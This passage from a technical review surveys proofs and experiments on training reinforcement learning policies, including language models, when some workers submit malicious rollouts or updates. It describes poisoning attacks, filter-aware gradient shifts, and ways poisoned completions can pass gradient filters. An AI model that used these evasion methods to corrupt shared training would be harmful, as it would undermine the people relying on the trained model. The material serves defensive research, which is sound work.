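The left side is the expected squared length of the policy gradient. When it is close to zero, no small change to the weights would raise the reward much. The policy may still be far from the best one, because the gradient is also zero at lower peaks in the reward and in flat regions.

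The term with T, the number of rounds, reflects the gap between the starting reward J₀ and the best possible reward J*. Ψ depends on how quickly gradients change as the weights change. The middle term is ordinary sampling noise, which falls as the total number of rollouts, KB, grows. The last term is the effect of malicious workers. It depends on B but not on K, except that it increases slowly with K through V.

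With ten workers, three of them malicious, the last term is 17.6σ²V/B. At 1,000 rollouts per worker, it is 0.49σ², about 300 times the sampling noise of 0.0016σ². If the network grows to 1,000 workers and 300 are malicious, sampling noise falls by a factor of 100, but the last term rises to 0.81σ². Doubling the rollouts per worker would nearly halve that term.

A corrected proof in the paper's appendix makes the whole bound four times larger. Each of the ten workers would then need about 270,000 rollouts per round to reduce the malicious term to 0.01σ², which corresponds to a gradient norm of 0.1σ. By comparison, INTELLECT-2 collected 4,096 rollouts per step from its entire network.

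Fan and colleagues also convert the theorem into the number of rollouts each worker needs. If x is the target for the squared length of the gradient, that number grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{x^{5/3}}\left(\frac{1}{K^{2/3}} + \alpha^{4/3}\right)$$

The bracket leaves out the constants and V, which make the malicious term much larger, so it overstates the benefit of joining a group. It equals 1 for a worker alone and 0.22 + 0.20, or 0.42, for ten workers with three malicious, an apparent saving of more than half of the work. With the constants and V included, the theorem bounds the squared gradient at 0.49σ² for the group and 0.008σ² for a worker alone, both late in training with 1,000 rollouts per worker. The group's bound is smaller only if fewer than about 5 percent of its workers are malicious. These are upper limits, and actual training can do much better.

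### Three malicious workers out of ten

Training did much better in Fan and colleagues' experiments. They used three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole (CartPole), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander), and making a two-legged figure run (HalfCheetah). Each experiment had ten runs, and three of the ten workers were malicious.

In one attack, the malicious workers sent random vectors. In another, they flipped the sign of their correct gradient and multiplied it by 2.5. On HalfCheetah, both attacks made two standard methods without a filter perform worse with ten workers than with one, while FedPG-BR did about as well as it did with ten honest workers.

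In a third attack, the malicious workers ignored the policy and acted at random, then correctly computed gradients from the resulting rollouts. This stopped the unfiltered methods from learning HalfCheetah at all, so bad rollouts can do serious damage even when every worker computes its update correctly. FedPG-BR withstood this attack too. A trainer that received the rollouts could detect the attack more directly by checking how probable the actions were under the policy.

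Fan and colleagues also tested attackers that knew the filter. These attackers used their own gradients to estimate the mean and spread of honest gradients, then sent the mean shifted by three times the spread. FedPG-BR performed only slightly worse. It also resisted the attack by Baruch and colleagues, but with three malicious workers out of ten, that attack's formula allows a shift of only 0.18 standard deviations. Baruch and colleagues used shifts of up to 1.5 standard deviations in their own tests.

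The experiments' settings don't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires δ to be at most about 0.0004 for HalfCheetah's batches of roughly 48 rollouts, but the experiments used 0.6. They also used the Adam optimizer, while the proof covers plain gradient steps. The policies had two hidden layers of at most 64 units.

Stronger attacks came later, including the one by Fang and colleagues that defeated FedPG-BR on CartPole with the same share of malicious workers. When they added random noise to the rewards to make workers' environments differ, the attack cut FedPG-BR's reward below 100, out of a possible 500. This is consistent with the theorem, which hardly limits the damage here because each worker contributed 16 rollouts per round, for which the malicious term is at least 26σ².

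### Guarantees about the best policy

*Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries* (Ganesh, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger kind of result, a limit on how far the learned policy's reward can fall short of the best possible. Each worker generates only two rollouts per round and sends a running average of its gradients, corrected for changes in the weights. This average becomes less noisy as training continues, so the workers don't need large batches.

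The proof covers any aggregation rule F that meets one condition, which Farhadkhani and colleagues introduced in other work:

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_K) - \bar{x}_{\text{honest}}\| \;\le\; \lambda \max_{i,j\ \text{honest}} \|x_i - x_j\|$$

The combined vector may differ from the honest average by at most λ times the largest difference between any two honest workers' vectors. In the earlier example with five numbers, the honest reports ranged from 0.7 to 1.2 and averaged 1.0. The trimmed mean's λ is 1/4 in that case, so its error could be at most 0.125, and it was 0.07.

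After T rounds, the shortfall in reward is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{b}}{1-\gamma} + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{KT}} + \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\log K + \log T}{T}}\right)$$

b measures how well policies of the chosen form can represent the best one, and γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. For the best rules, λ is roughly proportional to α. Each worker then needs a number of rollouts proportional to (1/K + α²)/x², ignoring logarithmic factors, to get within x of the limit set by b. With 100 workers, 10 percent of them malicious, 1/K and α² are both 0.01, so adding more workers at the same malicious share could at most halve the rollouts each one needs.

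For the median and the trimmed mean, λ also depends on the number of weights, d. It contains a factor equal to the smaller of √d and 2√(K − f), where f is the number of malicious workers. The table shows λ when 10 percent of workers are malicious.

| Rule | One weight | Billions of weights, 100 workers | Billions of weights, 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum diameter averaging | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
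| Trimmed mean | 0.11 | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Median | 0.56 | 10.5 | 33.3 |
| Krum | 2.06 | 2.06 | 2.06 |

Ganesh and colleagues call the trimmed mean optimal in its dependence on K and f, which is correct if the model is small and its size stays fixed. In a language model, the trimmed mean's guarantee gets worse as workers join. Minimum diameter averaging avoids this by finding the K − f vectors that lie closest together and averaging them. But a direct search has to compare every subset of that size. There are 120 such subsets when three of ten workers are malicious, and about 17 trillion when ten of 100 are.

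The proof also assumes that any change to the weights alters the policy's action probabilities by at least a minimum amount, proportional to the size of the change. Ordinary language models don't satisfy this. If a model has a separate output layer, adding the same vector to every token's row in that layer shifts all the logits equally and leaves every probability unchanged. Extending the guarantee to such models would need a different proof.

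In the experiments, three of the ten workers were again malicious, and the attacks were random vectors, random actions and flipped signs. All six rules tested reached the maximum reward on CartPole. On a harder pendulum task only some did, though minimum diameter averaging succeeded every time. Random actions were harder for the rules to handle because they affect the gradients only indirectly.

Ganesh and colleagues object that FedPG-BR's server generates its own rollouts, which could expose private data in federated learning. This risk matters less in an open network, where the trainer already has the prompts.

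### The cost that more workers can't remove

A better algorithm can't eliminate the α² cost, at least in simpler settings. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, prove this for Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action in each state and stores the estimates in a table. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their algorithm's error after n samples per worker is at most

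$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{vKn}} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{vn}}$$

where v is how often a worker visits the rarest combination of state and action. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid an error of order α/√n. Suppose v is 0.01 and each of 100 workers collects a million samples. With 10 percent malicious, both terms are 0.001. With 10,000 workers, the sampling term falls to 0.0001 and the malicious term stays at 0.001.

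The algorithm gets this result by keeping honest workers' reports precise. Each worker collects a batch of samples before it reports, and the server combines the reports with a trimmed mean to make one update per batch. Maity and Mitra deliberately don't let workers make several noisy updates of their own between reports. Their method needs few rounds of communication, and *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (2026) also reports nearly optimal gains from collaboration despite malicious agents.

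The paper drops the common assumption that samples from one worker are independent, which fails when each action leads to the next state. It also drops the common assumption that every worker sees the whole environment, though enough workers must cover each part. But it still requires a finite number of states. For a language model, each possible text so far is a state, and some of those texts are so rare that v is practically zero, which makes the bound useless.

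### Do the conditions hold for language models?

All of these proofs about updates require an honest majority. A robust rule gives every worker one vote, however much it contributes, but an operator can register several times. Grail's most productive worker produced about as much as 54 default setups, so its operator could pose as 54 ordinary workers and outvote 19 honest ones. To prevent this, the network would have to tie votes to something expensive to duplicate, such as a deposit.

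FedPG-BR and the algorithm by Ganesh and colleagues also assume that all workers face the same task distribution. This holds if everyone draws prompts at random from one pool, but not if workers specialize. Suppose ten honest workers are split, with seven on math prompts and three on coding prompts. As B grows, the tight threshold shrinks, but the gap between the average math gradient and the average coding gradient doesn't. With enough rollouts, a server that allows for three malicious workers would keep the seven math gradients and discard the three coding gradients. Maity and Mitra's result on partial coverage suggests giving each kind of prompt to several workers, so that honest reports can support one another.

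Differences between workers' environments cause difficulties even without attackers. *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) proves convergence in that setting, but finds that a policy that always picks the same action in a given state can be worse than other policies. It leaves the bias that these differences introduce to future work.

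The bounded-noise assumption is easier to satisfy in theory. When the trainer's formula limits a group's gradient to √2 × M, as described earlier, σ is finite if M is. But σ has to cover every completion the policy could produce, and most gradients are far shorter than the longest one, so a filter with that σ would remove very little. The server could estimate a smaller σ from the gradients it receives, as Fan and colleagues did in their experiments, but the proof wouldn't cover honest gradients whose noise exceeds that estimate. GRPO also divides by each group's standard deviation, so it doesn't estimate quite the same gradient as the methods in the theorem.

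The proofs for policy gradients also require workers to use current weights. A worker that is three versions behind may compute its gradient correctly and still fall outside the threshold, because the true gradient has changed. The server could wait for every worker, which would slow the network to the speed of its slowest worker, or widen the threshold, which would let attackers submit more distorted updates. Ganesh and colleagues list delayed workers and differing environments as future work.

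Pseudo-gradients raise a related problem. The condition with λ concerns only distances between vectors, so it still limits how far the combined vector can be from the honest average when workers send pseudo-gradients. But it no longer follows that the honest average improves the policy, because each pseudo-gradient sums steps that a worker took at different weights. Honest workers may also drift further apart over many local steps, which would loosen the limit because λ multiplies their largest disagreement.

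*Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) proves that agents in different environments each need fewer samples as more agents join, even when they take several local steps between reports. SARSA is similar to Q-learning but estimates the value of actions under the policy in use. The analysis covers differences between agents but not attackers. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (2026) combines local steps with a robust rule in an applied design for small electricity grids. Each grid trains locally and uploads the change to a shared part of its model, along with its average reward and a detection-quality score. The rest of the model stays with the grid, so grids with different equipment can cooperate.

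The guarantee for the ensemble defense by Fang and colleagues needs none of the conditions on noise, prompts or weights. Each group of workers trains a separate policy, so a malicious worker can spoil only its own group's policy. For continuous actions, such as how hard to push a cart, the defense combines the policies' choices with a kind of median. With five groups and two malicious workers, an attack can move the combined action by at most six times the largest pre-attack distance between it and any group's action. A language model picks from a list of tokens, so the groups would take a majority vote on each token, and the guarantee would hold only where the leading token was far enough ahead. The network would also have to train and run five models instead of one.

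## What has been proved about learning from corrupted trajectories?

A trainer that collects rollouts can learn a good policy even if an attacker rewrites a small share of them, at least in problems much simpler than language modeling. If the attacker can choose any rollouts to rewrite, some loss of reward remains no matter how much data the trainer collects. But if the corrupted rollouts all come from a minority of workers and the trainer knows which worker sent each rollout, the loss shrinks toward zero as workers collect more data.

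### An attacker that rewrites episodes

*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner whose environment an attacker can tamper with. At each step of a rollout, which the paper calls an episode, the learner sees a state and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and the next state. The attacker sees all of this, knows the learning algorithm, and can replace the reward and the next state with anything. Its only limit is that it can tamper with at most a fraction ε of the episodes in the whole run. If ε is 0.01 and the run has 100,000 episodes, the attacker can tamper with up to 1,000 of them and decide which ones as the run proceeds.

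This is the ε-contamination model for reinforcement learning. Most earlier work assumed that the attacker could change only rewards, or that so few episodes were corrupted that their share fell toward zero as the number of episodes grew.

In the algorithms that Zhang and colleagues analyze, each episode supplies one data point: a state, an action, and the total reward that followed. The attacker can choose all three in a corrupted episode, so the model also covers a worker that makes up its rollouts.

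### A gap no algorithm can close

For any learning algorithm, there is a problem on which, with probability at least 1/4, it falls short of the best possible total reward by ε/(2(1 − γ)). If each reward is at most 1, the total is at most 1/(1 − γ), so the gap is ε/2 of that maximum, or half a percent when ε is 0.01.

The proof uses two nearly identical problems. In both, the learner chooses action A or B and then lands in either a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, or a bad state, which gives no reward. B leads to the good state 50 percent of the time in both problems. With ε at 0.01, A leads there 49.5 percent of the time in one problem and 50.5 percent in the other, so B is the better choice in the first and A in the second.

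Suppose A's true success rate is 49.5 percent and the learner tries it 10,000 times. A should succeed about 4,950 times, but the attacker turns about 100 failures into successes. The learner then sees about 5,050 successes, as it would in the other problem, and can only guess which action is better. More data doesn't help, because the attacker can rewrite more episodes in a longer run. The probability in the theorem is one in four because the learner guesses wrong half the time, and the attacker can rewrite enough episodes to make the two problems look the same in at least half of all runs.

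### Natural policy gradient and limited lies

Natural policy gradient is a version of policy gradient that accounts for how strongly each weight affects the policy's choices. Zhang and colleagues' version describes each state and action with a list of numbers called features. Each round, it fits a linear formula that predicts total reward from these features, then makes actions with higher predictions more likely.

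This method has some protection even without a filter. If corrupted rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the policy ends up within order √ε of the best one. The proof has two parts:

- One corrupted episode can change the fit only slightly, because its features and its total reward are both limited in size. The squared error of the predictions therefore grows at most in proportion to ε.
- The policy's shortfall in reward grows with the square root of that squared error, which gives √ε.

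The attacker doesn't make the bound worse by concentrating its corrupted episodes in a few rounds. Corrupting 1 percent of the episodes in each of 100 rounds contributes an average of √0.01, or 0.1, per round. Corrupting all the episodes in one round and none in the other 99 contributes an average of only 0.01.

### How SEVER finds corrupted samples

If rewards have no limit, a single episode with a reported reward of a billion can ruin the fit. Filtered Policy Gradient, or FPG, deals with this by replacing the ordinary fit with SEVER, a filtering method that Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, developed for general machine learning. It works as follows:

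1. Fit the model to all the samples.
2. Compute each sample's gradient at the fitted model and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients spread out most.
4. Score each sample by the square of its gradient's extent in that direction.
5. Stop if the average score is low enough. Otherwise, drop the samples with the highest scores and go back to step 1.

A small group of samples can do much damage only if their gradients are large and point the same way. Such gradients also create an unusually wide spread in one direction, which SEVER checks for.

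Suppose each of 100,000 gradients has 400 coordinates, and honest coordinates vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An honest gradient then has a length of about 20. If an attacker controls 1,000 of the gradients and gives each a length of 20 in the same direction, a filter based on length would miss them. Along that direction, however, the squared distance from the mean of all the gradients averages about 1 for honest gradients and about 392 for corrupted ones.

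The theoretical version of SEVER picks a random cutoff between zero and the highest score and drops every sample that scores at or above it. In this example, that removes all 1,000 corrupted samples and about 260 honest ones. Over repeated rounds, the method removes at least as many corrupted samples as honest ones on average.

Diakonikolas and colleagues report that coordinated outliers often fit the learned model better than honest data do, so the simpler method of dropping the samples that fit worst can miss them. In their spam detection test, with 1 percent of the data corrupted, SEVER had an error rate of about 7 percent, compared with 13.4 to 20.5 percent for the other defenses. The error rate without corruption was 3 percent.

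SEVER filters the gradients of individual samples, which the learner computes itself. In FPG, these are gradients of the prediction error, not policy gradients. Each equals the sample's features multiplied by −2 times the difference between the reported and predicted totals. Because the features have limited length, a corrupted episode can have a very long gradient only if its reported total is far from the prediction.

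### From √ε to ε^(1/4)

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that SEVER's error is of order √ε, however many parameters the model has. Their guarantee holds with 90 percent probability per fit, which isn't enough for an algorithm that fits a new model every round. If 100 fits each succeeded independently with that probability, all would succeed in only about one run in 38,000. Zhang and colleagues therefore reworked the proof to bound the average error instead.

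With SEVER, the squared error of the predictions is of order √ε. The policy's shortfall grows with the square root of this error, so FPG's guarantee is of order ε^(1/4). The table shows these powers of ε without the constants, which can be large. It also includes a method that does its own exploration of the environment, whose bound has an extra factor of d², where d is the number of features.

| Result | Corrupted rewards | Order | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 |
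|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for every algorithm | Any size | ε | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Natural policy gradient | Between 0 and 1 | √ε | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| FPG | Any size | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| Policy gradient with exploration | Between 0 and 1 | d²ε^(1/7) | 0.52 × d² | 0.27 × d² |

FPG's bound scales as ε^(1/4), where ε is the corrupted share, so halving the bound means reducing ε by a factor of 16. Zhang and colleagues don't know whether a better algorithm could close the gap between ε^(1/4) and ε.

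The constants can make the bounds useless in practice. For natural policy gradient in a problem with a finite table of states, the bound is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{|A|\,\kappa\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^5}}$$

where |A| is the number of actions and κ measures how well the starting states cover the ones that matter. Take two actions, perfect coverage (κ = 1), and ε = 0.01. With γ = 0.5, the bound is 0.8 and the largest possible total reward is 2. With γ = 0.99, the bound is about 14,000 and the largest possible total is 100, so the theorem rules nothing out. The bound would only fall below 100 if less than one episode in two million were corrupted.

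### Six simulated robots

FPG worked much better in experiments than these bounds suggest. Zhang and colleagues built it on TRPO, a policy gradient method that limits how much the policy can change in one step, and tested it on six control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with 1 percent of episodes corrupted. In those episodes, the attacker reversed the sign of the rewards and multiplied them by a number between 1 and 64, chosen to do the most damage to each method.

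Ordinary TRPO failed completely on all six tasks, and a multiplier of 64 always did the most damage. FPG performed about as well under attack as TRPO did without an attack. In a separate demonstration with a multiplier of 100, a two-legged figure trained with TRPO learned to run backward, while one trained with FPG still learned to run forward.

A rough calculation helps explain these results. If all honest rewards have the same size, a multiplier of 64 reduces the average reward to 0.99 − 0.64, or 35 percent of its clean value. It also increases the typical (root-mean-square) size of a reward by a factor of about 6.5, so the remaining signal is hard to find in the noise. At a multiplier of 100, the average becomes slightly negative. At a multiplier of 4, the average stays at 95 percent of its clean value and the typical size increases by only 7 percent. This fits the results on Humanoid,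 the hardest task, where TRPO learned about as well as usual with multipliers of up to 4.

The filter also caught a larger share of the corrupted data as the multiplier increased. Small corruptions were harder to detect, but the ones tested did little damage.

The tested version differs from the one in the proof. It filters single time steps instead of whole episodes, and it removes a fixed share of the data, ε/2 in each of four rounds, which totals 2 percent here. The operator therefore has to supply an upper limit on ε, which the theoretical version doesn't need. If the limit were 1 percent and the true share 5 percent, the filter would leave most of the corruption in place. Each experiment had only three runs, and the attacker only reversed rewards, so the experiments didn't test an attack that tries to teach the policy a particular behavior while leaving the rewards normal.

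### When the server knows who sent the data

The ε-contamination model doesn't include where an episode came from, but in an open network each rollout can usually be traced to the worker that sent it. *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this information helps. In the paper's setting, workers send batches of data to a server, and a fraction α of the workers are Byzantine.

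The Weighted-Clique estimator combines the batch averages of a single quantity, such as the reward that follows a certain action. It first limits how much any batch can count. If the server allows for one malicious worker, the two largest batches count as if they were the size of the third largest. The estimator then draws a confidence interval around each batch's average, finds the largest set of intervals that share a common point, and averages the batches in that set, weighted by size.

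Suppose five workers measure a success rate whose true value is 0.50, and the fifth is malicious. The intervals below allow a total error probability of 5 percent.

| Worker | Samples | Counted as | Average | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.46 | 0.30–0.62 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 0.52 | 0.44–0.60 |
| 3 | 400 | 400 | 0.49 | 0.41–0.57 |
| 4 | 900 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.42–0.58 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.72–0.88 |

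Averaging all the samples gives 0.75. Weighted-Clique excludes the fifth worker, whose interval doesn't overlap any of the others, and returns 0.50. The fifth worker could get its batch accepted by reporting 0.65 instead, but this would raise the estimate only to about 0.535.

With K workers and n samples from each, the error is at most of order

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}} + \alpha\sqrt{\log K}\right)$$

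where σ measures the noise in one sample. Both terms shrink as n grows. Honest averages move closer together as batches get larger, so a malicious worker has to stay closer to them to avoid exclusion. An attacker that could rewrite 10 percent of everybody's samples could raise an average success rate from 0.5 to 0.6 no matter how many samples the server had. With 100 workers, 10 of them malicious, and 10,000 samples each, Chen and colleagues' full bound limits the error to about 0.02, with 99 percent confidence. At a million samples each, the limit is about 0.002.

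The size limit would be a serious drawback in a network where workers send very different numbers of rollouts, such as the earlier example in which one worker sends 74 percent and 19 others send the rest. Weighted-Clique would reduce the large worker's weight to 5 percent. If that worker were honest, the network would lose the benefit of about 73 percent of its rollouts. Chen and colleagues prove that this kind of loss is unavoidable, because no estimator could use even unlimited data from some honest workers to get a very small error.

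### Learning a policy from batches

Chen and colleagues use Weighted-Clique in two learning algorithms for problems with finitely many states and actions. Byzan-UCBVI works online, so the workers keep collecting data as the policy improves. All honest workers run the same policy. A worker requests an update from the server when its number of visits to some combination of state, action and step has doubled.

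The server then works backward from the last step of an episode. At each step, it sends the workers its current estimate of the value of every next state. Workers reply with one average and one count for each state-action pair, and the server combines the averages with Weighted-Clique. It adds a bonus for actions with little data so that the new policy explores them.

The workers never send their raw episodes, which reduces communication and keeps the data private. In a run of a million episodes per worker, each count can double at most 19 times. The server ignores further requests from a worker that has used up its quota, so a malicious worker can't force constant updates.

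Over n episodes per worker, the average shortfall of an honest worker's policy is at most of order

$$H^2 S\sqrt{A}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{Kn}} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

leaving out logarithms, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and H the number of steps in an episode. As in Maity and Mitra's bound for Q-learning, adding workers reduces only the first term.

The guarantee holds only if the malicious share of workers stays below a limit slightly under one third, although Weighted-Clique itself tolerates any malicious minority. The estimator needs data from more than 2αK workers. Because malicious workers may send nothing, the honest workers must reach that number on their own.

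Byzan-PEVI works offline, from a fixed collection of batches. Since it can't collect more data to check a promising action, it subtracts a penalty for uncertainty instead of adding a bonus. If too few workers have tried an action in some state, it values that action at zero. Its policy's shortfall also shrinks toward zero as honest workers supply more data, as long as enough of them cover the situations the best policy would reach. Uneven coverage weakens the guarantee, because the size limit discards more data.

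### What the proofs would need at language-model scale

Chen and colleagues' bounds grow with the number of states, so, like Maity and Mitra's bound, they are useless for language models. Chen and colleagues leave open whether their algorithms extend beyond finite tables.

Zhang and colleagues allow many more states, but they assume that expected total reward is a linear function of known features under every policy. Nobody has such features for language-model completions. Their bounds also grow with the number of actions, and would be about 224 times larger for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens than for two actions.

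The coverage condition requires that the learner be able to start episodes from situations that cover what the best policy would encounter. If the best policy spends 10 percent of its time in a situation that accounts for only 0.1 percent of the starting points, κ is at least 100 and the bounds are at least ten times larger than with perfect coverage. For a language model, good coverage could mean starting some rollouts from partly written solutions of the kind the best policy would produce, but the trainer may not have such solutions.

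SEVER needs more data as the number of parameters grows, although its error doesn't increase. In FPG's analysis, each round needs more than roughly d log d episodes, where d is the number of features. For 1.5 billion features, that is about 32 billion episodes per round.

Memory is another obstacle. A trainer normally adds up the gradients in a batch without keeping each one, but SEVER needs them separately to find the direction in which they vary most. For INTELLECT-2's 4,096 completions and 32 billion parameters, storing one gradient per completion in 32-bit precision would take about 524 terabytes. The trainer could compress the gradients, which would add approximation errors, or compute them repeatedly, which would take more time. Zhang and colleagues also name memory and time as obstacles to using SEVER with large networks.

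Later theory has improved some of the rates. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the best guarantees for learning from a fixed, corrupted dataset with linear functions are now proportional to ε. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies robust averaging to per-sample gradients in environments that change in response to the policy. But it assumes Huber's model, in which bad samples are added but the attacker can't choose which honest ones to replace. Neither result covers GRPO training of a language model, and no published proof appears to limit the damage there in terms of ε.

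### Filtering completions by their gradients

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, apply a per-sample gradient filter to language models. Their method, Dynamic Trajectory Valuation, takes the dot product of each completion's gradient with the average gradient of its GRPO batch. The trainer drops completions with a negative dot product because they would push the model against the average. Jia and colleagues report better and more stable training with GRPO and two other methods. The filter is based on the assumption that most gradients in a batch point in a useful direction, not on a proof about attackers.

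A completion with a large gradient can avoid removal because its own gradient is part of the average used to judge it. Suppose nine completions have the gradient (1, 0), where the first coordinate is progress on the task, and a tenth has (−1, 5). The average is (0.8, 0.5). The tenth completion's score is −0.8 + 2.5, or 1.7, so it stays in the batch even though its gradient points against the other nine. Jia and colleagues offer a variant that compares each completion with the average of the others, which gives the tenth a score of −1 and removes it.

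Neither version would reliably catch poisoned completions that earn full reward, like those Blagoev and colleagues used. If the tenth gradient were (0.1, 5), it would agree slightly with the other nine and pass both tests, even though nearly all of its effect would be in an unrelated direction.

SEVER would flag that gradient because of its large second coordinate. But it might also remove the most useful completions when applied to GRPO's policy gradients. If one completion in a group of 12 succeeds, its advantage is 11 times as large in magnitude as each failure's. With token gradients of similar length, its SEVER score could be about 121 times as high. *SALT* (2026) finds that GRPO gradients concentrate in a small number of directions even in ordinary training. The direction of greatest spread may therefore reflect the difference between right and wrong answers rather than an attack. This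 concentration could reduce the number of samples a filter needs, but the filter would still have to distinguish a rare success from a planted one.

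## Which guarantees carry over from one design to the other?

A trainer that knows which worker sent each rollout can compute a separate gradient for each worker and combine them with any rule designed for updates. A guarantee proved for update submission therefore also covers rollout submission, if the honest workers' gradients still meet its assumptions. Guarantees proved for rollout submission mostly don't carry over to update submission, because a server that receives only gradients can't recover the rollouts behind them. This argument is an inference from separate results about each design, as no published paper appears to make it for open reinforcement learning networks.

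### Computing each worker's update from its rollouts

The argument has four premises:

1. The update an honest worker would send depends only on its rollouts and the current weights, so a trainer that holds both can compute it.
2. The robust rule's guarantee allows malicious workers to send any vector.
3. Whatever rollouts a malicious worker sends, the gradient the trainer computes from them is a vector.
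4. The gradients the trainer computes for honest workers meet the guarantee's assumptions, such as limited noise and an honest majority.

If all four are true, FedPG-BR's convergence theorem, for example, also covers a trainer that filters per-worker gradients in the same way. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, makes a similar point about supervised learning. A defense against arbitrary models also covers poisoned data, because an attacker who can send any model can train one on poisoned data and send that.

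The trainer even has an advantage over a server that receives policy updates, because it computes the gradients itself. A worker therefore can't send a random vector or flip the sign of its gradient. FedPG-BR's theorem also assumes that every worker averages the same number of rollouts. The trainer can check this by counting the rollouts it receives, whereas the server has to rely on the numbers workers report.

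But correct arithmetic alone doesn't make the guarantee much stronger. The equivalence theorem by Farhadkhani and colleagues also applies when users give their data to a trusted central authority that does all the computing. They point out that a data poisoner can reveal its entire dataset and prove that it followed the protocol exactly.

The argument also applies to pseudo-gradients. For each worker, the trainer could start from the shared weights and take H steps on that worker's rollouts, as the worker would have done. With 20 workers and H = 8, the trainer would take 160 optimizer steps per round.

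Only the premise about honest gradients is in real doubt. It can fail when workers contribute unequal amounts, share groups with attackers, or unknowingly send a few corrupted rollouts.

### What a server can't recover from a gradient

Suppose one worker's four rollouts push a weight by 0, 0, 0 and 2.0, while another's push it by 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. A trainer that receives the rollouts could examine the one behind the 2.0, find that its reward was false, and drop it, which would reduce that worker's average from 0.5 to 0. A server that receives only the averages gets 0.5 from both workers, so it can't identify the false reward from these reports.

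Filtered Policy Gradient needs a separate data point for each episode, so a server can't run it on ordinary updates, which average over rollouts. Workers could send one gradient per rollout instead, but with a 32-billion-parameter model and 64 rollouts per worker, each worker would have to send about 4 terabytes per round. The server could then look for outliers, but it still couldn't tell whether a gradient came from a real rollout.

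Part of the guarantee still holds if the workers are honest and something else, such as a faulty environment, corrupts their episodes. Each worker can filter its own episodes before computing an update. But the corruption may be uneven. If 1 percent of all episodes are bad and they all come from one of 20 workers with equal numbers of episodes, 20 percent of that worker's episodes are bad. If its filter fails, the server has to treat it like a malicious worker.

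### Pooling the rollouts loses the guarantee

A trainer normally averages over all accepted rollouts in one batch. This discards the record of which participant submitted each rollout, which the argument depends on. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) prove how much this information helps in supervised learning in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*. They study a learner that receives datasets of equal size from several sources, a fraction α of which are malicious.

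If the learner keeps the sources separate and fewer than half are malicious, its error approaches the best possible as each source supplies more data. If it merges the sources first, no method for learning from the merged data can guarantee this. For some data distribution, the error exceeds α/(8(1 − α)) with a probability of more than 5 percent, however much data there is, where α is the fraction of sources that are malicious. With 10 percent of sources malicious, that threshold is 1.4 percent. The attacker is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from knowing which source supplied which data.

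For example, ten sources might send 900 examples each, with one kind of question making up a ninth of the honest data. The nine honest sources then supply 900 correct answers to it, while the malicious source uses all 900 of its examples to supply wrong ones. The two answers are tied in the merged data, even though nine of the ten sources support the correct one. If a trainer recomputes rewards, wrong answers no longer earn a reward. An attacker can still create the same tie over a choice that doesn't affect the reward, such as which of two libraries to import.

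Konstantinov and colleagues propose a method that compares every pair of sources. For each candidate model, it computes the average error on each of the two datasets, and it defines the distance between the sources as the largest difference across all models. It keeps a source that is close enough to at least half of the others, then merges the kept data and trains as usual. The method doesn't require knowing α. But nobody could search through every possible language model to find the largest difference, and the paper explicitly leaves aside how much computation the method needs. A trainer would have to compare something easier to compute, such as per-worker gradients, and rely on the guarantees for that comparison.

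### Converting α into ε

Guarantees about workers use α and guarantees about episodes use ε, so a network that wants to apply both has to convert between them. If worker i supplies n_i of the rollouts in the batch and corrupts a fraction q_i of them, then

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sum_i q_i\, n_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

For honest workers, q_i is 0. If all workers supply equally many rollouts and malicious ones corrupt everything they send, ε equals α. Blagoev and colleagues rely on this when they say that the number of participants doesn't matter in their experiments. One malicious node among four and two among eight both produce 25 percent malicious completions, so the honest models train on the same mixture.

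Suppose instead that volumes are as uneven as Grail's, with one worker sending 7,000 rollouts and nine others sending 128 each. If the large worker is malicious, α is 10 percent and ε is 86 percent. A quota on the rollouts that count from each worker brings ε down:

| Quota per worker | Rollouts in the batch | ε if the large worker is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,152 | 86% |
| 1,152 | 2,304 | 50% |
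| 512 | 1,664 | 31% |
| 128 | 1,280 | 10% |

The strictest quota discards 84 percent of the rollouts. Grail could lose many rollouts without running short, since it receives three to four times as many as its trainer can use. If the same ratio applied here, the trainer would need about 2,040 to 2,720 rollouts. The nine small workers supply 1,152, so the large one would have to provide the rest, or 43 to 58 percent of the batch. Reducing ε to 10 percent would therefore mean training on smaller batches or waiting longer for each one.

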